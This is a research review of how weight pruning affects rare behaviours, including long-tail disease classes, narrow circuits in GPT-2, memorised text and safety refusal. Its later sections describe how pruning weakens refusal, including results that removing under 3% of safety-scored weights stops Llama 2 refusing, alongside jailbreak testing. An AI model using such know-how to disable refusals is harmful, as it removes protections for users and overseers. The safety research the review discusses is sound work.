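The smallest counts in the table probably mean little. At a 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance alone. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet it affected almost as many classes as removing 30% of the weights, and it changed the network's answer on more images. The effects of removing 70% and 90% of the weights are too large to explain this way.

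The images affected by pruning were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images. About 44% of the affected images required telling very similar classes apart, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images in each case. The "rare" cases here are therefore often difficult or ambiguous, and a different answer to a mislabelled image isn't always a loss.

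Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, does less uneven harm than pruning. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2024 about safety training in language models. But the ImageNet study compared 8-bit storage with 90% pruning, which loses much more accuracy. When both methods had 76.46% accuracy, 8-bit storage affected 119 classes and pruning affected only 68.

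Pruning by weight size doesn't use a calibration set, so these losses can't come from rare cases being diluted in one. But the networks kept training during pruning, and common kinds of image had the most influence on how the remaining weights adapted.

### Rare diseases

Medical images allow a more direct test, because researchers know how often each disease appears in the training data. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections in which a few classes are common and others are rare. One contains chest X-rays with 20 labels, of which the most common had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. The other contains eight kinds of skin lesion, and the most common is about 54 times as frequent as the rarest.

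They pruned the image networks ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 in steps of 5%, up to 95% of the weights. They chose which weights to remove by size, at random, by SNIP (a first-order Taylor score), or by GraSP, which uses second derivatives to preserve gradient strength during later training. For each class, they measured average precision, which is high when the network ranks images that show the disease above images that don't.

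Under all four pruning methods, rare classes generally lost a fifth of their average precision at lower sparsity than common classes did. They also lost more at 95% sparsity. Researchers call this long-tail forgetting. SNIP best preserved performance on individual classes, including rare classes, but the rare ones still tended to decline first.

This doesn't establish that Taylor scores protect rare classes better than weight size does. Khalid and colleagues computed SNIP and GraSP scores on networks trained only on ordinary photographs, pruned them, and then trained them on the medical images. With the other two methods, they trained on the medical images first and didn't retrain after pruning. SNIP's advantage could come from the later training. Because the SNIP and GraSP scores were computed before the networks learned the medical images, the experiment also doesn't show how well a Taylor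 score finds the weights a trained network needs for a rare disease.

They suggest that networks develop more redundant ways of recognising common diseases, so losing some weights does less harm. The results for random pruning support this kind of explanation, since random pruning has no importance score to favour common classes. Noise may also account for some of the trend. One of the chest conditions had only 55 test images, so its measured precision could more easily drop by a fifth through chance.

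Khalid and colleagues also examined heat maps showing which parts of an image most affected the network's answer. They measured how much the brightest areas overlapped before and after pruning, and how much the network's confidence fell when those areas were hidden. SNIP kept the heat maps closest to the originals, but neither measure depended consistently on how common the disease was. At 95% sparsity, at least 99% of the gradients used to draw the heat maps were close to zero after pruning by weight size, compared with 30% to 76% after SNIP. The difference in training order also applies here.

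### Narrow skills in a language model

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested a narrow skill in GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million weights. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this skill to a circuit of 26 attention heads, some of which copy the correct name to the output.

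Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed whole heads or whole feed-forward neurons. They chose either those with the smallest weights or a random selection, without using gradients or calibration data. The table gives the results at 30% sparsity, with perplexity measured on simple stories.

| Removed | Perplexity | Chose the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 94.8% |
| Heads with the smallest weights | 23.4 | 51.4% |
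| Neurons with the smallest weights | 74.6 | 17.7% |
| Random neurons | 102.1 | 35.6% |
| Random heads | 140.1 | 36.4% |

Perplexity was a poor guide to how much of this skill remained. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights raised perplexity less than removing random heads did, but it damaged the skill more. Removing these neurons left all 26 heads in place, but the heads that normally copy the correct name now favoured the wrong one. Choosing between the two names at random would be correct 50% of the time.

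Faumi and Sumanathilaka present this as damage that ordinary evaluation can miss. An engineer would probably have noticed it, though, because perplexity rose more than sixfold and a test of the skill itself clearly showed the failure. At 70% sparsity, accuracy did not distinguish between two kinds of damage. It was 47.9% both after removing the heads with the smallest weights and after removing random neurons, but the first method removed the copying heads, while the second left them in place but contributing almost nothing.

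It is also unclear why the heads began to favour the wrong name. The paper's explanation is that pruning removed the largest neurons, which supply information the heads need. But according to its description of the method, pruning removed the smallest neurons.

The same pruning affected a second skill differently. The model had to complete a range of years with a later year, which the intact model did correctly 94.0% of the time. Removing 30% of the heads by weight size lowered this to 66.1%, and removing 30% of the neurons lowered it to 0.2%. One narrow test therefore can't show how pruning affects other skills. GPT-2 small also has no safety training, so neither skill directly shows what happens to refusal.

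### Removing memorised text

Losing a rare behaviour is sometimes welcome. Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word, which may expose private or copyrighted text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) tests whether removing attention heads that seem unnecessary for ordinary text reduces this repetition. The paper counts a passage as memorised if the model, given k tokens from it, reproduces the next k tokens exactly.

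They gave each head a gate that was open or closed, and trained the gates without changing the model's weights. The training penalised open gates and any rise in the loss on text from WikiText-103 or LAMBADA, two language benchmarks. This method uses gradients but isn't a first-order Taylor score, because it runs the model with many different sets of closed gates instead of extrapolating from the intact model.

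In GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the gates trained on WikiText closed 729 of 1,200 heads. The number of passages the model continued exactly for 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity on separate WikiText passages improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Across three models, both benchmarks and three passage lengths, the number of memorised passages fell by 44% to 94%.

Removing 729 heads at random left even fewer memorised passages, 330, but raised perplexity to 147. A model that can barely predict text will also fail to repeat it, so a fall in memorisation is useful only if the model still works. The random results need checking because the paper lists the same memorisation counts for GPT-2-XL after removing 558 or 729 random heads, which is probably a copying error.

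The pruned model may also have lost abilities that nobody tested. Training the gates on WikiText probably adapted the model to that kind of text, which could explain the better perplexity. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro don't report how the heads chosen on WikiText affect LAMBADA, or the reverse, and they tested no other general abilities.

Exact repetition is also easy to disrupt. If each token of a memorised passage had a 98% chance of being right, the model would complete only about 52% of 32-token passages without a mistake. After pruning, the average gap between GPT-2-XL's two highest logits fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised passages and from 2.02 to 1.76 on others, so the model was still unusually confident on memorised text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that other ways of prompting the model might still recover that text.

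### Damage to refusal

In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test of a Taylor score for safety. They pruned models that process both images and text, calibrating only on harmless images and instructions. Their version of SNIP takes the absolute value for each example before averaging, so gradients from different examples can't cancel. They removed half the weights from the language part of Qwen2.5-VL and measured the attack success rate on two sets of harmful requests.

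| Pruning method | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 90.8 |
| SparseGPT | 3.1% | 87.3 |
| SNIP | 6.4% | 88.7 |
| Wanda | 14.5% | 88.6 |

Pruning with SNIP lowered utility by about two points but more than tripled the attack success rate. The model gave unsafe answers to about 61 of 968 requests, up from 18 before pruning. Wanda's attack success rate was more than twice SNIP's, but their utility was almost the same, so an engineer looking only at utility would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

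This is good evidence that pruning by a Taylor score computed on harmless data can weaken refusal. It doesn't show that SNIP is generally safer than Wanda, since the comparison covers only one model. It also doesn't show that the pruned weights served only refusal, because the model may have lost some general ability that it needs to recognise harmful requests.

Li, Yi and colleagues pruned five other vision-language models with Wanda at the same sparsity, and all became less safe. Across the six models, safety worsened by 2.8 to 15.5 percentage points. It worsened most in Qwen2-VL, where utility also fell by almost ten points, so general damage may explain part of the safety loss.

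They also used Wanda to remove half the weights from two text-only models. On 100 harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 6% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions stayed at exactly 82.17%, which suggests that ordinary accuracy can hide the damage. However, an exact match is surprising after removing half the weights and may be an error in the table.

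### Restoring or protecting parts of the model

Hierarchical Safety Realignment, the paper's repair method, restores a very small number of the removed weights. It first turns off each attention head in turn and measures how much the model's response to harmful requests changes. It then restores weights in the heads with the largest effects, choosing those that rank high on a safety calibration set and reasonably high on a harmless one.

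After SNIP pruning, the repair lowered Qwen2.5-VL's attack success rate from 6.4% to 4.2%, recovering about half of the lost safety, while restoring only about 15 weights for every million removed. It recovered 27% after Wanda pruning and 34% after SparseGPT. Results for Wanda varied widely across models, from 15% of the lost safety in one Llama-based model to slightly more than all of it in another that had lost only three points. In the text-only Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell only from 23% to 19%. The method changes only attention heads, so it can't restore weights that pruning removed from the feed-forward layers.

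Li, Yi and colleagues also tried restoring all the removed weights in the selected heads. This put back many more weights but gave slightly worse safety, which they take as a sign that some weights work against refusal. The evidence for this is thin, because the attack success rates in the two models they compared differed by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points, or two requests and one request out of 500.

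Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tried to prevent the damage instead. They started from Probe Pruning, which chooses which channels to skip each time the model runs. Much like Wanda, it scores channels by their weights and activations, without using gradients. Their version, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, compares the current activations with those recorded on harmful and harmless prompts. If the current activations are more similar to the harmful set, it keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts.

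With 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of prompts with this protection, 38% with plain Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. On Gemma-3-12B, protection raised the refusal rate over plain Probe Pruning by only 13% in relative terms. The protected versions also agreed more often with the intact model about which prompts to refuse, which suggests that they weren't simply refusing more harmless prompts. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the paper's table shows 74% agreement with protection and 62% without it, but some figures in the paper's text don't match the table, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

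Patel and colleagues assume that the channels most active on harmful prompts include those responsible for refusal. Some of these channels may only help process the harmful subject matter. The protection also depends on a harmful prompt producing activations similar to the stored ones, so it may fail on an unfamiliar kind of request.

### Reports that pruning improves safety

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found that light pruning made some models harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. They used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three 7-billion-weight models. They then combined 225 harmful tasks with 10 jailbreak prompts and counted only a clear refusal as safe.

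At 20% sparsity, Llama-2 Chat refused an average of 8.5% more often across five categories of harm. At 30%, it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna 1.3 also improved with light pruning, while Mistral Instruct, the least safe of the three before pruning, hardly changed. General abilities declined slightly at 20% sparsity, with accuracy on a broad knowledge test falling from 48.3% to 47.5%. Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning made attention more focused, so the story around the harmful request in a jailbreak distracted the model less from the request itself.

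Their other tests add little support. On a second set of 5,720 requests, Llama-2 Chat refused 5,699 before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity. They also tried automatically generated attacks on ten requests, of which four succeeded against the intact model and none against the version with 30% sparsity. They report this difference as statistically significant, but an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.09, and the 30% level had the best result of four pruning levels.

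In *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, Li, Wang and Duan (2026) got mixed results from standard pruning. They gave vision-language models a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, then measured the share of harmful requests that led to a safe response. The table compares each model on three sets of harmful requests, before and after Wanda removed half of its weights.

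| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailbreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B | 82.0% → 57.2% | 91.5% → 82.2% | 60.4% → 71.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 91.6% → 77.2% | 86.6% → 95.8% | 93.6% → 96.4% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 78.0% → 94.4% | 96.8% → 100.0% | 85.0% → 88.9% |

Li, Wang and Duan also designed a pruning score to improve safety. It resembles Wanda's, but replaces the size of the activations with how much they increase when the model receives a safety instruction. Pruning then removes weights whose inputs respond little to that instruction. At 20% sparsity, this raised LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B's average safe-response rate from 78.0% to 83.9%. The score measures the response to a safety instruction on images of subjects such as guns and alcohol, so this improvement is consistent with the evidence that ordinary calibration causes damage.

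### Why the results differ

The amount of pruning explains some of the disagreement. At their best setting, Hasan and colleagues removed only about 7% of the weights in Llama-2's transformer layers, because they pruned only the attention layers, which hold about a third of those weights. Li, Yi and colleagues found that the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL rose from 6.8% to 10.7% at 40% sparsity and to 22.2% at 50%. But sparsity doesn't explain all of it, because Patel and colleagues found weaker refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat after removing only 15% of the channels eligible for pruning. Removing whole channels may do more damage than removing scattered weights.

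Pruning's effect on safety also depends on the model, but a model's initial safety doesn't reliably predict the outcome. Hasan and colleagues saw the greatest improvement in the model that was safest at the start. Among the six models that Li, Yi and colleagues pruned with Wanda, the three that were safest at the start lost the most safety. Those three had more safety to lose, and Li, Yi and colleagues also pruned much more heavily than Hasan and colleagues did.

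The choice of safety test probably accounts for much of the disagreement. In the table above, the same pruned version of LLaVA became 25 points less safe on one test and 11 points safer on another. The sparsity, calibration data and weights were the same, so only the requests can explain the opposite results. A study that used only one of these tests could have concluded that pruning made the model safer or less safe, depending on the test.

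Researchers also define safety differently. Hasan and colleagues counted an irrelevant or incomplete answer as a successful jailbreak, while Li, Wang and Duan counted any response that a judge model classified as harmless as safe. A badly damaged model that produces nonsense would be unsafe under the first rule and safe under the second. On the same harmful tasks and jailbreak prompts, Li, Wang and Duan found that Llama-2 Chat's rate of safe responses rose from 69.6% to 75.2%, even at 50% sparsity. Their scoring rule may help explain this increase, but the two studies also pruned different parts of the model.

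One of their control experiments shows how a loss of ability can look like safety. They repeated their pruning method with a general instruction to be helpful in place of the safety instruction. At 50% sparsity, LLaVA gave safe responses to every request in FigStep, which hides harmful requests in pictures of text. But its accuracy on questions about text in images was only 47.5%, compared with 57.5% when they used the safety instruction to choose weights. A model that can't read a harmful request is unlikely to give a harmful answer to it, and they attribute much of the apparent gain in safety to this loss of ability.

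Calibration data may also contribute. Xu and colleagues found that the choice of data affected SparseGPT more than Wanda, plausibly because SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights. In the Qwen2.5-VL experiment, SparseGPT did the least damage to refusal even though the calibration data contained no harmful requests. Its adjustments may have preserved behaviour that the data didn't cover, but one model isn't enough evidence to establish this.

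Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Li, Wang and Duan repeated their method on Qwen2-VL-7B with six different samples of 128 calibration examples. The safety results varied modestly at 20% sparsity but much more at 50%, where most of the damage to refusal appeared.

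## How can influence on one behaviour be weighed against utility cost?

An engineer who has a behaviour score and a utility score for every weight still needs a rule for combining them to choose which weights to prune. To remove an unwanted behaviour, the engineer looks for weights that matter a lot for that behaviour and little for anything else, whereas compressing a model without losing a rare behaviour means looking for weights that matter for neither that behaviour nor utility.

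### A knapsack problem

Let $b_j$ be the estimated influence of weight $j$ on the behaviour, and $u_j$ the estimated utility cost of removing it. The engineer sets a budget $U$ for the total utility cost. If the effects of removing several weights simply add up, the task is to choose the set $S$ that solves

$$\max_S \sum_{j \in S} b_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in S} u_j \le U$$

Choosing the set of weights with the most influence on one behaviour, within a limit on lost utility, is a knapsack problem, like packing the most valuable items that a bag can carry. Weights in a real network interact, so the solution is only approximate. The chosen weights must also influence the behaviour in the same direction, because their absolute scores add up even when their real effects cancel.

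Here are five invented weights:

| Weight | Utility cost $u$ | Influence $b$ | $b/u$ | $b-u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | −1 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | −7 |
| C | 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 5.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 1 |

Ranking by $b$ alone puts A first, at a utility cost of 10. Removing C instead gives two thirds of the influence at a twentieth of the cost. Ranking by the ratio $b/u$ takes this cost into account. If the total utility cost is limited to 1, the engineer removes C and D, for a total influence of 6.3 at a cost of 0.7, and no other choice within the limit has more influence.

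The ratio rule can fail when single items use up much of the budget. With a budget of 3.5, the engineer again takes C and D first, and then E no longer fits. Removing C and E instead would use the whole budget and have a total influence of 10. The rule's choice never falls short of the best one by more than the influence of the first weight that doesn't fit, so the shortfall hardly matters when choosing among millions of weights with tiny effects. It can matter for attention heads or channels, which are fewer and larger.

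The other common rule ranks weights by $b - k\,u$, where $k$ is the amount of influence on the behaviour that is worth one unit of utility. Removing every weight with a positive difference removes the same weights as a ratio cutoff of $k$. The two rules can differ when the engineer removes a fixed number of weights. The top two by ratio are C and D, while the top two by difference, with $k = 1$, are C and E. D has a high ratio only because its effect on utility is small, and its influence on the behaviour is also small.

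The ratio is also sensitive to errors in small utility costs. A weight with an influence of 0.001 and a measured cost of 0.00001 has a ratio of 100, so it ranks above C, even though removing it barely changes the behaviour. If the measured cost is low only because of the choice of calibration set, removing the weight may do real harm to utility.

Engineers who prune for speed solve knapsack problems, in which they keep the units with the highest total importance that fit within a limit on running time or computation. *Knapsack Pruning with Inner Distillation* (2020) and *Structural Pruning via Latency-Saliency Knapsack* (2022) use dynamic programming, which finds the best choice for every smaller limit and builds up to the full one. *Soft Masking for Cost-Constrained Channel Pruning* (2022) instead chooses how many channels each layer keeps, because the time or computation a layer needs also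 depends on the number of channels in neighbouring layers. Running time is easier to determine than utility cost, because engineers can measure it on the actual hardware, whereas they have to estimate utility cost from a calibration set.

### The ratio in practice

Researchers have used the ratio mostly for unlearning, removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to write code. They scored each neuron by its average absolute activation on code, divided by its average absolute activation on other text plus a small constant to prevent division by zero. This combines two scores in the same way, but it is not a Taylor score because it uses no gradients. They removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step.

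*PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) uses gradients to make a similar comparison for image models. For each group of weights, it divides the size of the gradient on the data to forget by its size on the data to retain. It then divides an ordinary importance score by this ratio, so groups tied to the unwanted data get lower scores and are more likely to be pruned. If the ordinary score were $u$ and the ratio were $b/u$, the result would be $u^2/b$. This is more cautious than ranking by $b/u$ because it counts utility twice, so a large loss of utility weighs more heavily against removal.

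### Taking one set away from another

The set difference needs no exchange rate between influence and utility. The engineer lists the top fraction $q$ of weights by behaviour score and removes from that list the top fraction $p$ by utility score:

$$S(p,q) = \mathrm{Top}_q(b) \setminus \mathrm{Top}_p(u)$$

In the invented example, the top two by behaviour are A and C, and the top two by utility are A and B, so only C remains. Wei and colleagues introduced this rule to look for safety-critical weights. It depends only on ranks, so a difference in scale between the two sets of scores doesn't affect it.

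Ranks also discard the size of each utility cost, which the budget depends on. If C had a utility cost of 7.9 instead of 0.5, it would still rank below B, and the set difference would still select it. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) raises a related objection to hard cut-offs, which treat a weight just over the threshold the same as one far beyond it. Its method shrinks the selected weights instead of deleting them, and the shrinkage is greater for weights that matter more for the data to forget, relative to the data as a whole.

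It can be better to include some weights that matter for both the target behaviour and general utility. *SIMU* (2025) compared two ways of choosing neurons for unlearning in a language model. One used neurons critical only to the unwanted data, and the other added neurons critical to both the unwanted and the wanted data. The second gave better overall results and preserved more of the wanted knowledge. But SIMU retrains the chosen neurons, so a shared neuron can keep its useful role, which deletion would destroy. *Forget-It-All* (2026), which removes concepts from image generators, found that sparing a moderate share of general-purpose neurons gave the best balance between forgetting and image quality.

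### Protecting two abilities during compression

In compression, the engineer instead wants to keep weights that matter for either utility or the behaviour. Suppose three of the five weights can stay. Ranking by utility alone keeps A, B and E, and deletes C, the second most important weight for the behaviour.

One solution is to rank the weights separately by each score, with 5 for the most important, and use the higher of each weight's two ranks.

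| Weight | Rank by $u$ | Rank by $b$ | Higher rank | Sum of raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The maximum of ranks keeps A, B and C. Compared with ranking by utility alone, it lowers the influence lost from 6.3 to 4.3 but raises the utility cost from 0.7 to 3.2. Adding the raw scores would keep A, B and E and lose C again. Averaging the ranks would give B, C and E the same score, so the outcome would depend on how the engineer breaks ties.

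Taking the maximum of the raw scores also keeps A, B and C here, but only because both scores have similar scales. If all the behaviour scores were a tenth as large, the higher of C's two scores would be 0.6, and the engineer would keep E instead.

### Reasoning and steering in a driving model

In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested the maximum of ranks on Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a driving model from NVIDIA. A vision-language model takes in camera images and writes a short explanation of what the car should do. A second network, the action expert, then uses the vision-language model's internal state to predict the car's path. The vision-language model therefore serves two purposes, each with its own loss. One loss measures how well it predicts the written reasoning, and the other measures how well the whole model predicts the path.

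Kim and colleagues used gates on attention heads and feed-forward channels to compute first-order Taylor scores for two losses, one for the written reasoning and one for the car's path. They used 100 driving clips and took the absolute value for each clip before averaging. The two rankings largely agreed in the early and middle layers but diverged after layer 21 of 36. In the late layers, the reasoning score depended mostly on text tokens, while the path score also depended on images and the car's recent movement. Even on the tokens of the written reasoning, the rankings agreed poorly in much of the network, so the units that help write an explanation may not be the ones the action expert needs to use it.

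Their method, Mixture-of-Objective Pruning, ranks the units in each layer separately by each score, takes the higher of each unit's two ranks, and removes the units for which this is lowest. The table compares it with pruning by either score alone and with three existing methods, none of which included retraining. Path error is the average distance from the recorded path to the closest of six predicted paths, over 6.4 seconds. The last two columns show accuracy on LingoQA, a set of 500 questions about driving scenes. The percentages are shares of the whole model's parameters.

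| Method | Path error, 24% removed | Path error, 30% removed | Questions, 24% removed | Questions, 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of ranks | 0.95 m | 1.24 m | 68.8% | 47.4% |
| Path score only | 1.01 m | 2.82 m | 37.0% | 1.6% |
| Reasoning score only | 1.58 m | 5.15 m | 30.2% | 27.0% |
| Týr-the-Pruner | 0.95 m | 2.05 m | 34.2% | 6.2% |
| LLM-Pruner | 1.45 m | 2.53 m | 44.8% | 34.2% |
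| Wanda | 2.98 m | 2.90 m | 9.2% | 7.2% |

The intact model had a path error of 0.84 m and answered 73.2% of the questions correctly. Always answering "yes" would score 37.6%, so at 24% pruning most of the other methods had lost any measurable ability to answer questions about the scene. The maximum of ranks kept most of that ability. Its advantage in predicting paths was small at 24% pruning and large at 30%.

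This is strong evidence that a score for one objective can miss units needed for another, because the single-score versions used the same clips and removed the same number of units per layer. However, all the results for this model come from one set of 100 calibration clips, and the paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of test examples but not the choice of calibration clips. In a smaller model from the same family, the rankings for attention heads already disagreed in the early layers, so the rankings don't diverge at the same depth in every model. The maximum of ranks still gave the lowest path errors in the smaller model.

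Kim and colleagues also compared ways of combining the scores at 24% removal. Averaging the ranks scored 67.0% on the driving questions, about the same as taking the maximum rank. Taking the maximum of the raw scores reached 59.2%, and averaging them reached only 14.0%. They attribute the weaker results with raw scores to a difference in scale, since the path scores were about 1.6 times as large on average. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the raw scores did worse than using either score alone. A few units with extreme scores may have distorted the average more than the overall difference in scale did.

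### Mixing general and task data

In *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine two sets of Wanda scores, one computed on 128 examples of general web text and the other on 128 examples from the training data of three multiple-choice tests. For each input channel of a layer, they compare the norms of its activations on the two datasets. If the norms differ by more than a threshold $\alpha$, the channel's weights get their score from the dataset with the larger norm. Otherwise, the channel counts as shared, and its weights get the sum of both scores.

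All the weights in a channel share the same activation norm, so the dataset with the larger norm also gives the larger Wanda score. With $\alpha = 0$, the method therefore takes the maximum of the raw scores, and with a very large $\alpha$ it takes their sum. If the engineer applies the same rule directly to the invented scores with $\alpha = 0.5$, A, B and C are kept. With $\alpha = 1.5$, E becomes shared and its scores add up to 7, so it replaces C, which still has only its behaviour score of 6. Tian and colleagues consider this bonus for shared weights appropriate, but it puts weights that serve only a rare behaviour at a disadvantage.

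They tested the method on Qwen-3 32B. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy over the three tests.

| Share removed | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, task-aware | Accuracy, Wanda | Accuracy, task-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.38 | 8.45 | 67.34% | 68.36% |
| 75% | 23.72 | 28.47 | 34.00% | 35.37% |
| 90% | 1856 | 1281 | 24.80% | 25.55% |

At 50%, the method gained one point of accuracy with almost no increase in perplexity. At 75%, it gained 1.4 points, but perplexity rose by 20%. Tian and colleagues call this "comparable", which is hard to justify. At 90%, both versions were close to random guessing. Tian and colleagues report no comparison with Wanda calibrated on a plain mixture of the two datasets, so the gains may come from the task data rather than from how the method groups channels.

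### Trade-off curves

A trade-off curve shows how much the behaviour changes for each amount of utility lost as the engineer removes more weights. Either of two rules can look better if they are compared at only one operating point, such as a single sparsity level. The table shows what happens as the engineer removes the five invented weights in order of influence or in order of ratio.

| Weights removed | By influence: total cost | By influence: total influence | By ratio: total cost | By ratio: total influence |
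|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 15 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 19 | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 21.5 | 20 | 13.7 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 20.3 |

With a budget of 1, the engineer can remove something only by following the ratio rule. With a budget of 10.5, the engineer gets an influence of 15 with the other rule but only 10.3 with the ratio rule, because A no longer fits after C, D and E. Comparing the rules after two removals would also be misleading, because the engineer following the other rule has by then lost 15 times as much utility.

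Pochinkov and Schoots plotted such a curve for OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta. Accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on other text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on other text had fallen by 20%. A reader might conclude from the first point alone that pruning can't remove most of the ability to write code, or from the second alone that any removal does serious damage. The curve also shows that, as pruning continued, accuracy on code fell by less for each further drop in accuracy on other text.

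The shape of the curve helps show whether two abilities use different weights. If the behaviour changes sharply before utility starts to fall, the abilities are at least partly separable. If both fall in proportion, they probably depend on many of the same weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They removed weights that help a model write harmful answers, at several levels of sparsity, and compared models before and after safety training. The safety-trained versions showed a larger drop in harmful answers for the same loss of accuracy on trivia questions.

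### Choosing thresholds on separate data

The engineer has to choose $k$, $\alpha$ or the two cut-offs of the set difference, usually by trying many values. The best result will then look better than it is. Suppose 100 combinations of cut-offs are all equally good, and each accuracy measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 100 will appear to be about 2.5 points better than the average, purely by luck. Errors are usually correlated when every combination is tested on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

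Choosing individual weights creates the same problem. A rule that favours a low $u$ tends to select weights whose effect on utility the calibration set happened to underestimate, so the real loss of utility is likely to exceed the budget. The safest procedure uses three separate datasets, one to compute the scores, one to choose the thresholds and one to report the result. Orgad and colleagues chose their thresholds on held-out validation data and tested the pruned models on a different collection of harmful requests. Tian and colleagues show how accuracy varies with $\alpha$ on one of the three tests they use to report their results. If they also used that test to choose $\alpha$, part of their one-point gain could come from picking the value that happened to score best on it.

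### What one measure of utility leaves out

Every rule so far treats utility as one number, usually from one dataset, so it can miss damage to other abilities. The driving model pruned by its reasoning score lost 24% of its parameters but still predicted the intact model's written explanations better than any other pruned version except the one that used both scores. An engineer who defined utility as the loss on those explanations would have thought pruning had done fairly little damage. But the model did worse on questions about the scene than one that always answers "yes". Kim and colleagues conclude that the score had preserved the ability to generate this kind of text, but not a general understanding of the scene.

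Using many benchmarks helps, but they can all miss the same problem. Orgad and colleagues tested their pruned models on general knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning, and found most of these abilities largely intact. But the pruned models refused harmless requests for financial advice more often. General benchmarks contain few such requests, which resemble those the model has learned to refuse.

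A utility measure can also reward the wrong thing. In one set of simulated drives, the intact driving model scored 0.750 out of 1, the version with 24% of its parameters removed by the maximum of ranks scored 0.828, and the version with 30% removed scored 0.866. Yet the same pruning made predicted paths less accurate and answers about the scene worse. Kim and colleagues point out that the simulator gives credit only for following the human driver's original route, although the model receives no directions. The intact model sometimes chose another valid route. They estimate that this rule lowered its score by 0.037 points, which would explain at most a third of the 0.116-point gap between it and the most heavily pruned version.

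An engineer can set a separate limit on utility loss for each ability instead of combining them into one score. If removing C lowered utility by 0.5 on web text but by 7 on code, a single limit based on web text would allow its removal, and a second limit for code could prevent it. With the set difference, the engineer can exclude the top weights for every dataset that matters, but each added dataset leaves fewer candidates. If a different random 5% of the weights were important for each of ten datasets, the engineer would have to exclude about 40% of the model. Real datasets have many important weights in common, so the actual share would be smaller.

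## Do safety-specific scores find the weights behind refusal?

Scores computed on refusals find weights that affect refusal much more than randomly chosen weights do. It is less certain that these weights are specific to refusal, because many of them also matter for utility, and using a different set of harmful requests selects noticeably different weights.

### Removing high-scoring weights from Llama 2

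Later studies often compare their results with those of Wei and colleagues, who experimented in 2024 on the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues computed SNIP and Wanda scores from the smaller model's own refusals, and their form of SNIP takes the absolute value for each example before averaging. They measured utility as average accuracy on six sets of questions, on which the intact 7B model scored 0.58.

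Removing the weights with the highest safety scores made the 7B model stop refusing altogether, but it also lowered the model's average accuracy to about 0.35. Random guessing would average about 0.375, because three of the six question sets have two possible answers and three have four, so the pruned model had lost all measurable ability to answer the questions. This result is weak evidence about refusal, because a model also stops refusing when it can no longer write a grammatical sentence.

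The set difference, which leaves out weights that also rank high for utility, separated safety from utility much better. Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. The 13B model behaved similarly. When the researchers also used adversarial techniques to get around the model's refusals, removing less than 1% of the weights had the same effect, and accuracy stayed above 0.53. They conclude that the weights behind refusal are sparse, which might explain why other researchers have found refusal so easy to disrupt.

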